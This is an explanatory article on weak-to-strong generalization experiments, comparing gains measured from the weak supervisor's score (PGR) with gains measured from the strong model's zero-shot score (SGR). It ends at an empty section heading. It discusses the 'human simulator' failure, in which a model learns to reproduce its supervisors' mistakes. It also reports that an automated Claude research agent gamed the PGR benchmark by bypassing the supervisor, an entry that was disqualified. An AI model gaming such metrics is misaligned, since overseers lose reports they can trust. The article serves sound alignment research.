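# Measuring weak-to-strong gains from the strong model's zero-shot score or from the weak supervisor's score

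## The weak-to-strong experiment and the four scores it can compare

A weak-to-strong experiment trains a capable AI model on labels from a less capable model, then measures how well the capable model does the task. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the design in December 2023 to study, with ordinary models, how people might train AI systems that outperform them at the work those people have to judge.

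In most published runs, the strong model ends up more accurate than the weak supervisor whose labels it learned from. Researchers usually measure this gain from the weak supervisor's accuracy. But the strong model could often do some of the task before training on those labels, so they can also measure the gain from its zero-shot accuracy, and the two results can differ a lot.

### Why a small model stands in for people

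Companies steer language models largely with human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and further training pushes the first model toward answers that the reward model rates highly. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A person could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, so the model would train on labels that contain errors.

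Testing this directly would require a model much more capable than its human supervisors and a source of correct answers that the humans lack. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, described humans as the future "weak supervisors" of such systems. The OpenAI team kept the gap in ability but replaced the humans with a small model. The researchers can then use any task with known answers, because they can hide the answers from the strong model and keep them for grading. The experiment also runs quickly because it needs no human labellers.

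Burns and colleagues named two flaws in the analogy that probably make the results look too good. A future model that has read a lot of human writing may be very good at predicting what a person would answer, including the mistakes, while today's large models have had no particular practice at predicting small models' mistakes. Today's models have also already read text in which people do many of the test tasks, so the ability may be easier to bring out than a superhuman ability would be.

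### What the strong model can do before anyone supervises it

The strong model starts as a base model, which is a language model that has only been pretrained. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). About 60% of them came from a filtered crawl of the web, and most of the rest came from other web pages and books. Nobody labels this text for any task, but plenty of it contains questions with their answers.

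*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard definitions of several ways to get a base model to do a particular task. Finetuning continues training on labelled examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, and changes the model's weights. Few-shot prompting leaves the weights unchanged and puts some solved examples in the prompt, usually 10 to 100 in that paper. Zero-shot prompting gives the model only an instruction in ordinary language.

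The number of examples in the prompt can change a model's score even when its weights stay the same. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. Brown and colleagues wrote that the zero-shot setting can be "unfairly hard", since even a person may not know what form an answer should take without seeing an example.

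A zero-shot prompt for a weak-to-strong task can be very simple. For SciQ, a set of science questions, Burns and colleagues told the model that it would see a question followed by an answer and should respond with 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise. A strong model's accuracy with such a prompt is its zero-shot score, Z.

### The three training runs

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took roughly ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Their main tests were 22 public language datasets on subjects including ethics, commonsense reasoning and the sentiment of tweets. They converted each dataset into yes-or-no questions, splitting multiple-choice questions into separate items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer. They balanced the items with right and wrong answers so that guessing scores 50%.

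The procedure then has three steps:

1. The researchers split a dataset in half and finetune a small model on the correct labels of the first half. This is the weak supervisor. They run it on the second half and record its predictions, which become the weak labels.
2. They finetune a large model on the second half using those weak labels. This is the strong student. It gets no correct labels at any point.
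3. They finetune another copy of the large model on correct labels. This is the strong ceiling.

Step 1 splits the data because a model can memorise the answers it trained on, so the weak supervisor's labels on the first half would make it look more accurate than it is. Its errors on the second half are those it makes on new questions. The labels are also "soft", meaning the supervisor gives a probability that an answer is right, such as 0.7, instead of a plain yes.

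The student made two passes through its data, and the researchers stopped the training early based on how well it matched the weak labels on a separate validation set. Using correct labels to choose the stopping point would have given the student help that it should not have. On the language tasks, doing so raised the recovered share of the gap by about 10 percentage points compared with using weak labels.

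Step 3 would be impossible in the situation that the experiment imitates, because there would be no correct labels. The ceiling is a reference point for measuring the student's performance. Burns and colleagues loosely describe it as everything the strong model knows about the task, but it is also the result of one training recipe and can change with that recipe. When they gave the strong model an extra round of text prediction on the reward-modelling data before the labelled training, the model trained on correct labels also improved, so they had to measure the student against the higher ceiling.

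That makes four scores, all from the same test questions and all graded against correct answers:

| Score | Model | Labels it trained on for this task |
|---|---|---|
| W | Weak supervisor | Correct labels |
| S | Strong student | The weak supervisor's labels |
| C | Strong ceiling | Correct labels |
| Z | Strong model, prompted with an instruction only | None |

The last column shows that W is the score of a small model that had correct labels, while Z is the score of a large model that had none. The experiment's design does not determine which score is higher.

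### The performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues summarised each experiment with a single number, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%. The student has closed 10 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 10/20 = 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

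The PGR formula does not include Z, so in the example PGR is 0.5 whether the strong model scored 50% or 75% when prompted. A score of 50% is no better than guessing, while a score of 75% would mean that training on the weak labels lowered the model's score by 5 points. Burns and colleagues measured zero-shot scores for some of their tasks, but as a comparison alongside PGR. The supervision gap recovered (SGR) instead measures the gain from Z.

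### Why a student can beat its supervisor

It is a little surprising that S exceeds W at all, because the training rewards the student for reproducing the supervisor's labels, errors included. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data the student should learn to reproduce them perfectly, for a PGR of zero. They hope for elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge it already has. If pretraining has already given the strong model a good internal representation of, say, whether a scientific statement is true, then it only has to learn from the weak labels that it should report this, and doesn't have to learn any science from them.

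How much a student improves on its supervisor depends on the kind of errors in the labels. In one synthetic test on SciQ, Burns and colleagues built weak supervisors that used only part of the information available to the student, so that the student could copy them exactly. The student improved on them very little. Then they made labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct answers at random. These errors had no pattern for the student to learn, and it scored well above the accuracy of its labels. Errors from real small models seem to fall between these two cases. Students learned some of their supervisors' mistakes, but larger students learned fewer than smaller ones.

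Theorists still disagree about how much of this comes from pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call it the essential prerequisite. In their analysis, pretraining places the strong model close enough to a good solution that weak labels can improve it, up to a limit set by the supervisor's bias. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) starts from a setting where the student has no such advantage. Teacher and student fit the same kind of linear regression, and the student trains on too few teacher-labeled examples to reproduce the teacher exactly. The disagreement affects how to interpret a PGR. If the gain comes from pretraining, the strong model may have been able to achieve some of it without the supervisor. A gain from imperfect copying is possible even if the strong model had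 learned nothing about the task beforehand.

### The results of 2023

PGR was positive almost everywhere that Burns and colleagues looked, though its size varied a great deal between kinds of task.

The 22 language datasets gave the best results. Even when very weak supervisors trained far larger students, the students recovered more than 20% of the gap, and for the largest students PGR was often above 50%. PGR rose with supervisor size and with student size, which is encouraging for the supervision of increasingly capable systems.

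Results were weaker in chess, where the models had to find the best first move in a puzzle. PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew.

Students did worst on reward modelling, where they had to predict which of two chatbot answers a human labeller preferred, using the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. They usually recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is probably the most worrying result, because reward modelling is the task closest to how companies align their models.

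The most striking number came from a change to the training objective. Ordinary finetuning penalises the student for departing from the weak label. Burns and colleagues added a "confidence loss", which also penalises it for departing from its own current best guess:

loss = (1 − α) × (distance from the weak label) + α × (distance from the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1)

"Distance" here is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for a predicted probability that differs from its target. The weight α rose from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, training this way raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Smaller students did slightly worse when trained this way.

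That is a large improvement, and the method works by letting the student rely on what it already knew before this training. At α = 0.75, three quarters of the weight in the student's training target is on its own rounded guesses and one quarter is on the weak labels. The weak labels had already partly influenced those guesses earlier in the run, so one cannot simply credit three quarters of the result to the strong model.

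### What the number is used for now

The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervising Llama 3 8B, which is about sixteen times larger. It scored the models by ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen incorrect one. PGR was positive on 21 datasets. On four others, the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling were all practically perfect, so there was no gap to recover. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). Burns and colleagues had also found little benefit at that scale, so this result hardly contradicts theirs.

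By 2026 PGR had become a target for automated research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that looked for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work. When the researchers then tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training systems, it gained only half a point, which was within the noise.

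In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on that project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran the strong model with a carefully optimised zero-shot prompt as one of the baselines to beat. This gave them the fourth score, but they still defined a PGR of 0 as no improvement over the weak teacher's score, W.

On a set of mathematics problems, an agent in the project noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. It dropped the supervisor and told the strong model to pick the most common answer. Anthropic caught this and disqualified the entry. But PGR is calculated from only the three scores, so a strong model that reaches 70% by ignoring its supervisor gets the same PGR as one that reaches 70% by learning from it.

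In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study students that learn from several weak supervisors at once. They prove that none of three achievements implies the others: beating the combined labels the student trained on, beating the best single supervisor, and matching a student trained on correct labels. Their student is a linear learner that starts from zero, so it has no ability before training that could serve as a fourth benchmark. A pretrained language model does have such ability, sometimes a considerable amount, which raises the question of what a strong student must beat before anyone can say that its supervision helped.

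## The case for counting from the weak supervisor

Burns and colleagues used the weak supervisor's score as the baseline, and later experiments at EleutherAI and Anthropic did the same. The main reason for this choice is the OpenAI team's worry that the strong model might learn to predict its supervisor's answers instead of giving its own best ones. The OpenAI team also had doubts about prompting, and if those doubts are right, today's zero-shot scores are a poor guide to how future models will behave.

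### Copying the supervisor or surpassing it

Suppose people train a very capable model to judge whether code is safe, using their own labels, and they always miss a certain kind of security flaw. The model could learn to report whether the code is safe or whether a person would think so. Reporting what a person would think fits the training labels better, because it also reproduces the labelers' mistakes. Theorists had described this failure before 2023 and called it the "human simulator".

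A student that copies all its supervisor's answers has S = W, so its PGR is zero. To get above zero, a student has to correct more errors than it adds. Suppose the supervisor answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A student that disagrees with it on 3 of those 60 and on 12 of the other 40 adds 3 errors and corrects 12, so it scores 60 − 3 + 12 = 69.

If the strong model scores 55% when prompted, the supervisor scores 70% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that copies the supervisor perfectly scores 70%. Its PGR, counted from the supervisor's score, is 0, but its SGR, counted from the zero-shot score, is 15/35, or 0.43. Both figures are correct, and the student did improve on the prompted strong model. But a researcher who is looking for copying would want a perfect copy to score zero, and I think this is the best argument for using the weak supervisor's score as the floor.

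A PGR of zero does not prove that the student copied its supervisor, since a student that corrected ten of the supervisor's errors and made ten new ones would also have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues therefore looked for copying directly.

### The evidence that students copy

Their simplest measure was agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. In the example above it is 57 + 28 = 85%. With ordinary finetuning, agreement was high on all three kinds of task and at every model size, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Both can be right on at most W of the questions, so any agreement beyond W must come from shared errors.

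Shared errors are weaker evidence of copying than they look. On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. Some questions are hard for every model, so a student would share some errors even with a supervisor whose labels it had never seen.

The changes in accuracy during training are harder to explain away. On the reward-modelling task, the student's accuracy typically rose throughout training when student and supervisor were close in size. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall well before the student had seen every example once. Ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises particular training examples, can hardly explain the fall, because each example was still new to the student. The student seems to have been learning general patterns in its supervisor's errors.

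The OpenAI team estimated how much PGR was lost by training to the end, using correct labels to pick the best moment to stop. PGR at that moment was 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training on the language tasks, and around 5 points higher on reward modelling. These figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be a lucky one. The confidence loss, which lets the student hold to its own guesses, reduced the problem. For large gaps between supervisor and student on the language tasks, stopping by correct labels instead of weak ones added 15 points with ordinary finetuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

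In a February 2024 talk, Burns and colleagues gave a reason to expect this pattern. A large network can contain a smaller one, so a strong student could in principle reproduce its supervisor exactly. Longer training pushes the student toward doing so, and more data can therefore lower PGR.

Theoretical work partly agrees. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, when data is abundant, the student fits every correctly labelled example early in training, while its overall training error is still large. Stopping at that point lets it beat its supervisor, though early stopping is not strictly necessary in that paper's setting. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* finds one regime in which the student improves on its teacher only if the number of teacher-labelled examples falls within a bounded range, and another in which extra labels help if the student network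 is wide enough.

How fast a student copies its supervisor's errors also depends on which labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different errors. When they put the errors on the longest questions, an easy pattern to learn, the student picked them up much faster than it picked up a real weak model's errors. When they placed the errors at random, the student often kept improving throughout training.

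They also ran an extreme test in which copying took no effort. They added a sentence giving the weak supervisor's verdict to the end of every question, then asked the model what it thought. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary finetuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, though on several tasks the student still improved on its supervisor by a fair amount. Average PGR was therefore almost exactly zero, as it should be when the student can easily copy its supervisor.

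This matters more for future models, which may imitate people much more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small language model. If that happens, S will fall towards W, and a measure with its zero at W will show this by falling towards zero.

A positive PGR is less informative. It rules out perfect copying, but it does not show that the weak labels helped, because a student can also beat its supervisor by ignoring it, as happened with the Claude agent's disqualified entry in mathematics. If the strong model's zero-shot score is above W, a student that learned nothing from the weak labels and answered as it would have when prompted would still get a positive PGR.

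### What people would otherwise rely on

A second argument concerns the decision the experiment simulates. The small model stands in for human supervisors, so W represents the accuracy of their own judgement.

Suppose a company's reviewers correctly classify 70% of code samples as safe or dangerous, and a strong model trained on their verdicts gets 80% right. The company has gained 10 points over relying on its reviewers, and S − W is the natural measure of this gain. If the model had also scored 70%, training it might have saved time and money, but the judgements would have been no more accurate.

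Anthropic describes the scale in a similar way, treating a strong model that is only as good as its weak teacher as the worst case. But a student can do worse than its teacher, and this probably happened in Anthropic's own project. When the researchers moved the agents' second-best method from chat preferences to other tasks, it reached a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that the method relied heavily on the strong model's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics. This also suggests that some of the 0.75 came from what the strong model could already do.

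The larger problem with the argument is that the company has a third option, which is to prompt the strong model and use its answers without training it on the reviewers' verdicts. If the prompted model gets 78% right, training adds 2 points. So it makes sense to measure the gain from W or Z, whichever is higher.

Burns and colleagues answer this with their reason for studying finetuning. Prompting a base model with examples encourages it to predict some useful kind of human text, while finetuning encourages it to output what it has learned, however it learned it. A base model with a better understanding of code than any person might still, when prompted, write the verdict that a person would write. Its zero-shot score would then stay near human level, and the reviewers' accuracy would still fairly describe what the company had before.

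This is plausible, though the researchers offer it as an intuition, not a finding. It is also an odd reason to leave Z out. If Z is close to W, the two floors will give similar results, and reporting both takes almost no extra work. If Z is well above W, the intuition was wrong and readers would want to know.

People have some idea how far to trust their own judgement, but they could not check a prompted model's answers on questions too hard for them. This may be another reason to count from the weak supervisor, although they could not check the trained student's answers either. In the 2024 talk, Collin Burns raised the open problem of how to tell whether a model has generalised in the right way when no reliable labels exist to test it.

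### Prompts change Z and leave W alone

The weak supervisor's score, W, has the practical advantage that it doesn't depend on how the strong model is prompted. It is fixed once the researchers have trained the small model and recorded its predictions. The strong model's zero-shot score, Z, can change a lot with the wording of the prompt, because a base model that is capable of answering a question may still fail to do so if the prompt doesn't make the task clear.

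Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, measured how much plain prompting can understate a model's ability. They first trained each model by reinforcement learning on a single labelled example, mainly to teach it the task's format. They then trained it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding responses that matched its own most common one. On a clinical diagnosis test, base models scored poorly with plain prompting but reached accuracy comparable to that of human doctors after this training.

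Wen and colleagues had a similar problem when an agent's method failed to help Claude Sonnet 4. The method relied on the base model's own preferences between pairs of chat answers, and these were too faint to correct the weak labels. The researchers suspected that they had asked in the wrong way, because they had only made the model choose between A and B in a single token, without letting it reason first.

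So a single zero-shot score is an unreliable baseline. W is more stable, but it also depends on how small a supervisor the experimenters choose and how they train it. In one example from the 2024 talk, a GPT-2-level supervisor scores about 62% and the GPT-4 ceiling is about 90%. A larger supervisor would have raised the scale's zero point. S and C depend on training choices too. When Wang and Heckel finetuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples, its accuracy on a standard test varied by more than 16% depending on the source of the examples.

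A bad prompt lowers Z, which understates the strong model's unaided ability and overstates the student's gain over it. This is a reason to try several prompts and publish the results, but hardly a reason to measure only from W.

### Pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues had a more interesting objection to prompted scores. Their models were already trained on text in which people do the test tasks, a flaw in their analogy that they call pretraining leakage. Questions very like those in SciQ, for instance, almost certainly appear in GPT-4's pretraining text, perhaps on a forum. Pretraining text could not contain human examples of a superhuman ability, which a model might instead develop through reinforcement learning.

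The point arose partly from results on seven language datasets, where prompting worked badly for most model sizes but far better for the largest. With five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest models came close to finetuned ones on many tasks. When the five labels came from a weak supervisor, prompting matched or beat ordinary weak-to-strong finetuning for the largest students, though finetuning with the confidence loss was generally still better. The researchers accepted that, for models of this size, simple prompts could bring out much of the relevant knowledge.

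They then suggested that this might not last. They conjectured that leakage raises prompted scores more than finetuned scores. A base model continues text, so prompting should work especially well when the prompt resembles text the model learned to predict. Finetuning depends less on this resemblance, because the labels show the model what to output. If the conjecture is true, leakage inflates Z today in a way that it won't for superhuman tasks, and an experiment that counts from Z will underestimate the benefit of supervision.

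Burns and colleagues stated that this was a conjecture. They did not test it, but hoped to see it tested in future work.

Later research bears indirectly on the conjecture that exposure to a task in training data raises prompted scores more than finetuned ones. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, compared datasets released before and after various models' training data was created. The models, which included the GPT-3 series, did surprisingly better on the older datasets, even after the researchers allowed for difficulty. On classification tasks that could not have been in the training data, prompted models rarely showed a statistically significant improvement over always giving the most common answer. This is good evidence that exposure inflates prompted scores, at least for models of that generation, but it doesn't show whether exposure raises them more than finetuned scores.

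Wang and Heckel's experiments come closer to that comparison. In published scores for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, versions with extra training in reasoning beat the base model by an average of 27 points. After all of the models went through the same practice procedure, the difference almost vanished. Familiarity with the task had raised the prompted scores far more than the scores after training, as the conjecture would predict. One model, trained on the outputs of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, still kept an advantage. The familiarity in these experiments came from finetuning on similar problems, not from pretraining text, so the conjecture itself remains untested.

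Even if leakage has inflated Z, W isn't necessarily the safer floor, because leakage can raise S and C too. Suppose W = 60%, S = 70% and C = 80%, for a PGR of 0.5. If leakage added 5 points to both S and C and nothing to W, the PGR without it would have been 5/15, or 0.33. In practice the weak supervisor was pretrained on the same text, so W has probably risen too, and the net effect is hard to guess. Leakage distorts the difference S − Z only if it changes S and Z by different amounts.

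Chess shows another difficulty. GPT-4's pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so the base models could already suggest decent moves when given the moves so far. Some students trained by much weaker supervisors scored lower than the same model did zero-shot. Training on bad labels made these students worse at finding the best move, even if the high zero-shot score was due to leakage, because they started with the same knowledge of those games.

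Researchers can also reduce leakage by choosing datasets that a model cannot solve by remembering its pretraining data, as Wen and colleagues tried to do. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) warn more generally, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, that common test sets may make unsupervised methods look too good.

### A student that nobody can prompt

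Burns and colleagues ran one experiment without this kind of leakage, using images. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The strong models came from DINO, a method that trains networks on images without labels. A DINO network turns a picture into a long list of numbers, or features, that capture what is in it. The researchers tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The DINO networks had never seen class labels for ImageNet or any other classification task.

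AlexNet labelled 40,000 ImageNet pictures. The researchers left the DINO networks unchanged and trained a linear probe on top of each, meaning a simple classifier that takes weighted sums of the features. They tested the results on another 10,000 pictures, with these accuracies:

| Strong model | W (AlexNet) | S | C | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

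Both students beat AlexNet. The second network gained more accuracy, 7.6 points, but had the lower PGR because its ceiling was much further above AlexNet's accuracy.

Neither student has a zero-shot score. A DINO network takes no written instructions and has no output for "goldfish" or "fire engine", so there are no answers to score until somebody trains a probe. A researcher could group the pictures by similar features, but somebody would still have to match each group to a category.

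The only obvious substitute for Z is the score from guessing, about 0.1%, which is a very poor floor. Counted from there, a probe on ResNet-50 that copied AlexNet perfectly would recover 56.5 of the 63.6 points up to the ceiling, or 89%, and the actual student would recover 95%. Nearly all of the apparent success would come from learning what the categories are called, and the improvement on AlexNet would be barely visible. W is clearly the more useful floor here. The labels also almost certainly helped, because the strong model could not have named a single category without them.

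The experiment shows that a student can surpass its supervisor on a task it never saw anyone perform. The test is small, with only two networks, and a linear probe on fixed features may be less able to copy AlexNet's mistakes than a fully finetuned model. It also doesn't test the conjecture about prompting, because comparing prompted and finetuned scores requires a model that can be prompted. The language models in the main experiments can be prompted, and the largest of them already did well on many of the same tasks before seeing any weak labels.

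## The case for counting from the strong model's unsupervised score

Anyone who trains a strong model on weak labels could first have prompted it for answers, using a little computing time and no labels. The argument for counting from the zero-shot score is that supervision should get credit only for improving on those answers.

Training on a weak supervisor's labels can even make the strong model worse. Suppose a company's code reviewers are right 70% of the time, and the strong model scores 80% when prompted but 77% after training on their labels. The trained model beats the reviewers by 7 points, but the labels the company paid for lowered the model's score by 3 points.

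### Supervisors who stay the same while models improve

The argument gets stronger as models improve, because human supervisors' accuracy stays about the same. Suppose the reviewers are still right 70% of the time. One generation of models scores 75% when prompted and 90% after training on correct labels, and the next scores 85% and 95%. If the reviewers' labels have no effect, each student only matches its zero-shot score. SGR is then zero for both generations, but PGR rises from 0.25 (5/20) to 0.6 (15/25). A researcher who looked only at PGR would conclude that weak supervision works better on more capable models, which is what people hope to find.

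Burns and colleagues found that PGR rose with student size on their language tasks. Better pretraining could produce some of that rise even if the labels contributed nothing. But better pretraining doesn't automatically raise PGR, since PGR fell with student size in chess.

Researchers still use PGR to compare training methods. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a method that, compared with training with the confidence loss, raised PGR from 61% to 65% on SciQ and from −11% to 15% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The weak supervisor was GPT-2, a model from 2019. Someone deciding whether to use GPT-2's labels at all would also need to know how well the strong model does on BoolQ without them.

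### Telling the model what people want

When the OpenAI team shared its paper on an online forum for alignment researchers, one reader extended the idea of simply asking the model. The reader imagined people choosing between two actions of a superintelligent system when they understand neither. They would choose more or less at random, so their choices would carry no information about what they want. The reader thought it would make more sense to tell the system in words to do a good job and not hurt anyone, and argued that with a model that follows instructions well, this would be at least a strong baseline, and presumably better than training on preferences that everyone knows to be bad.

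This argument assumes, as the reader acknowledged, that people would find it easier to teach a model to follow instructions in general than to teach it a particular task they don't understand. They could train it on many instructions where they recognise good behaviour, and hope that it also follows instructions whose results they can't judge. The reader made an exception for a model that was only pretending to be aligned, but expected all such techniques to fail on that model. Someone replied by recommending the appendix in which the OpenAI team sketches how weak-to-strong techniques could help align superintelligent systems, but didn't address the point about the baseline.

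The reader's baseline is the zero-shot score of an instruction-following model, which is harder to beat than a base model's. People have already supervised that model on other tasks, so its score on a new task is "unsupervised" only in the sense that nobody has supplied labels for that task. The proposal works if supervision on tasks that people can judge carries over to tasks that they can't.

### The supervision gap recovered

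Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, made the fullest early case for counting gains from the strong model's unsupervised score, though they tested a related kind of generalization. Like Burns and colleagues, they started from the problem that people make many mistakes when they label hard questions. Even people who have a PhD or are studying for one can get as many as 40% of some physics problems wrong. Hase and colleagues trained models on easier questions with correct labels, rather than on bad labels, and then tested them on hard questions.

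They measured the result with the supervision gap recovered:

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three scores come from hard test questions. "Easy" is the model's score after training on easy questions, "Hard" is its score after training on hard ones, and "Unsupervised" is its zero-shot score. SGR is 0% if training on easy questions gives the same score as zero-shot prompting, 100% if it gives the same score as training on hard questions, and negative if it makes the model worse than zero-shot.

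Hase and colleagues contrasted a baseline set by the unsupervised strong model with one set by a weaker model. They wrote that an unsupervised strong model can greatly outperform a supervised weaker one, and it did in their experiments. They repeated the point in slides for a talk, listing the choice of baseline first among six differences from the OpenAI paper.

In the slides, the model scored 83.1% on hard questions from ARC, a set of American school science questions, when prompted, 89.7% after training on easy questions and 89.9% after training on hard ones. Counted from the prompted score, SGR is 6.6/6.8, or 97%. If a weaker model scored 70% on the same questions after training on correct labels, PGR counted from that score would be 0.66 before the strong model was trained and 0.99 after it was trained on easy questions. Most of the PGR scale would then measure the strong model's lead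 before training rather than the effect of supervision.

The slides also describe the purpose of the research as elicitation, including of knowledge that the model's trainers lack. If that is the aim, it is natural to measure gains from how much of that knowledge the model already shows when simply asked.

### How they ran the experiments

The researchers used four public datasets, and divided each into easy and hard questions in several ways. These were some of the main divisions:

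| Dataset | Questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science, four options | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics subjects) | Four options | High school | College |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no trivia that requires combining facts | 1 or 2 steps | 4 or 5 steps |
| GSM8K | School mathematics, no options | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps |

The researchers also divided questions by expert ratings of difficulty, the thinking skill required, the length of questions and answers, and the probability that smaller language models assigned to the right answer. Questions that were hard by one measure were often easier by another. Accuracy generally fell as difficulty rose, whichever measure the researchers used.

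Most experiments used the base versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. The researchers also tried Mixtral-8x7B, Qwen-72B and a version of the largest Llama 2 trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

They supervised the models in three ways. They prompted them with 8 or 10 solved examples, which they called in-context learning and counted as a kind of training. They trained linear probes on the models' internal features. They also finetuned models with QLoRA, which uses little compute because it trains only a small number of added weights. The probes and QLoRA used 160 examples, because a fair comparison needed equal numbers of easy and hard ones, and MMLU had only 603 college questions, most of which they had to keep for testing. They ran each experiment with five random selections of training examples.

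The researchers scored the zero-shot baseline fairly generously. For questions with answer options, they took the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer. A base model could therefore get a question right without writing a well-formed reply, which removes one common reason for a low zero-shot score. GSM8K has no options, so they gave the model a template for working through a problem step by step. They also considered step-by-step prompting for StrategyQA, but chose to score the options because that gave better results.

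### What labels added to the prompted model

The paper gives raw accuracies for Llama 2 70B with examples from the whole range of difficulty, tested on the whole range. These aren't the scores behind the SGR results on hard questions, but they show how much correct labels could add:

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Linear probe | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 85.9% | 91.8% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
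| MMLU subjects | 48.3% | 56.8% | 53.0% | 52.8% |
| StrategyQA | 62.4% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 75.1% |
| GSM8K | 4.8% | 56.2% | not used | 52.6% |

On ARC, where guessing scores 25%, the prompted model got 86% of the questions right. The best use of correct labels added less than 6 points on ARC and 8.5 points on the MMLU subjects. On StrategyQA, the few-shot and QLoRA figures come from models that wrote out their reasoning, while the zero-shot model didn't, so labels alone do not explain the whole difference. Without written reasoning, few-shot prompting reached 70.0% and QLoRA 66.4%.

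With few-shot prompting on hard test questions, SGR was 96% to 100% on ARC (depending on how the researchers defined difficulty), 97% on MMLU, 79% on GSM8K and 72% on StrategyQA. With QLoRA, it was also between 70% and 100% on every dataset except GSM8K, where training on easy questions carried over less well to hard ones. Results for the other large models were similar, and on MMLU SGR was close to 100% for all three sizes of Llama 2.

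Correct labels on easy questions were nearly as useful as correct labels on hard ones, which is good news for people who can label only the easy questions. The 97% does not represent a large improvement in accuracy, though, since it amounted to 6.6 points on the ARC questions.

SGR is also imprecise when the gap between the zero-shot score and the ceiling is small. If the gap is 6.8 points, a student that scores one point higher gains 15 percentage points of SGR. With the imaginary 70% supervisor as the floor, the same point would add 5 percentage points of PGR. Hase and colleagues estimated 95% confidence intervals for SGR that allowed for the choice of both test questions and training examples. The results were 96% ± 10 for ARC by grade, 97% ± 59 for MMLU, and 72% ± 93 for StrategyQA. The StrategyQA interval includes zero, so the easy examples may have added nothing when the test used only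 hard questions. Testing on questions of every difficulty narrowed the interval to 87% ± 32.

The researchers also tried much easier training questions. With few-shot prompting, 8th-grade science questions from ARC gave an SGR of 74% on college-level MMLU questions, while 3rd-grade questions gave 57%. Hase and colleagues concluded only that performance may begin to decline when the gap in difficulty gets large enough, and their caution seems right. If correct labels raised accuracy by about 8.5 points on the college questions, as they did on the MMLU subjects as a whole, the 17-point fall in SGR is only about 1.5 points of accuracy, or nine questions out of 603. Closing more than half the gap with ten 3rd-grade questions is still rather impressive.

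### What the labels cost

If supervision is judged by how much it improves on the strong model's unsupervised answers, which need no labels, then the cost of labels matters too. Hase and colleagues assumed that a label for a hard question costs twice as much as one for an easy question, and trained linear probes on 10 to 320 examples. For the same labeling budget, training on easy questions usually gave better results on hard tests than training on hard questions.

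They then added errors to the labels, assuming that people mislabel hard questions twice as often as easy ones. On the MMLU subjects, training on easy questions became the better choice once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. People who can't label hard questions reliably may therefore do better to leave them out of the training data.

### Applying the measure to weak labels

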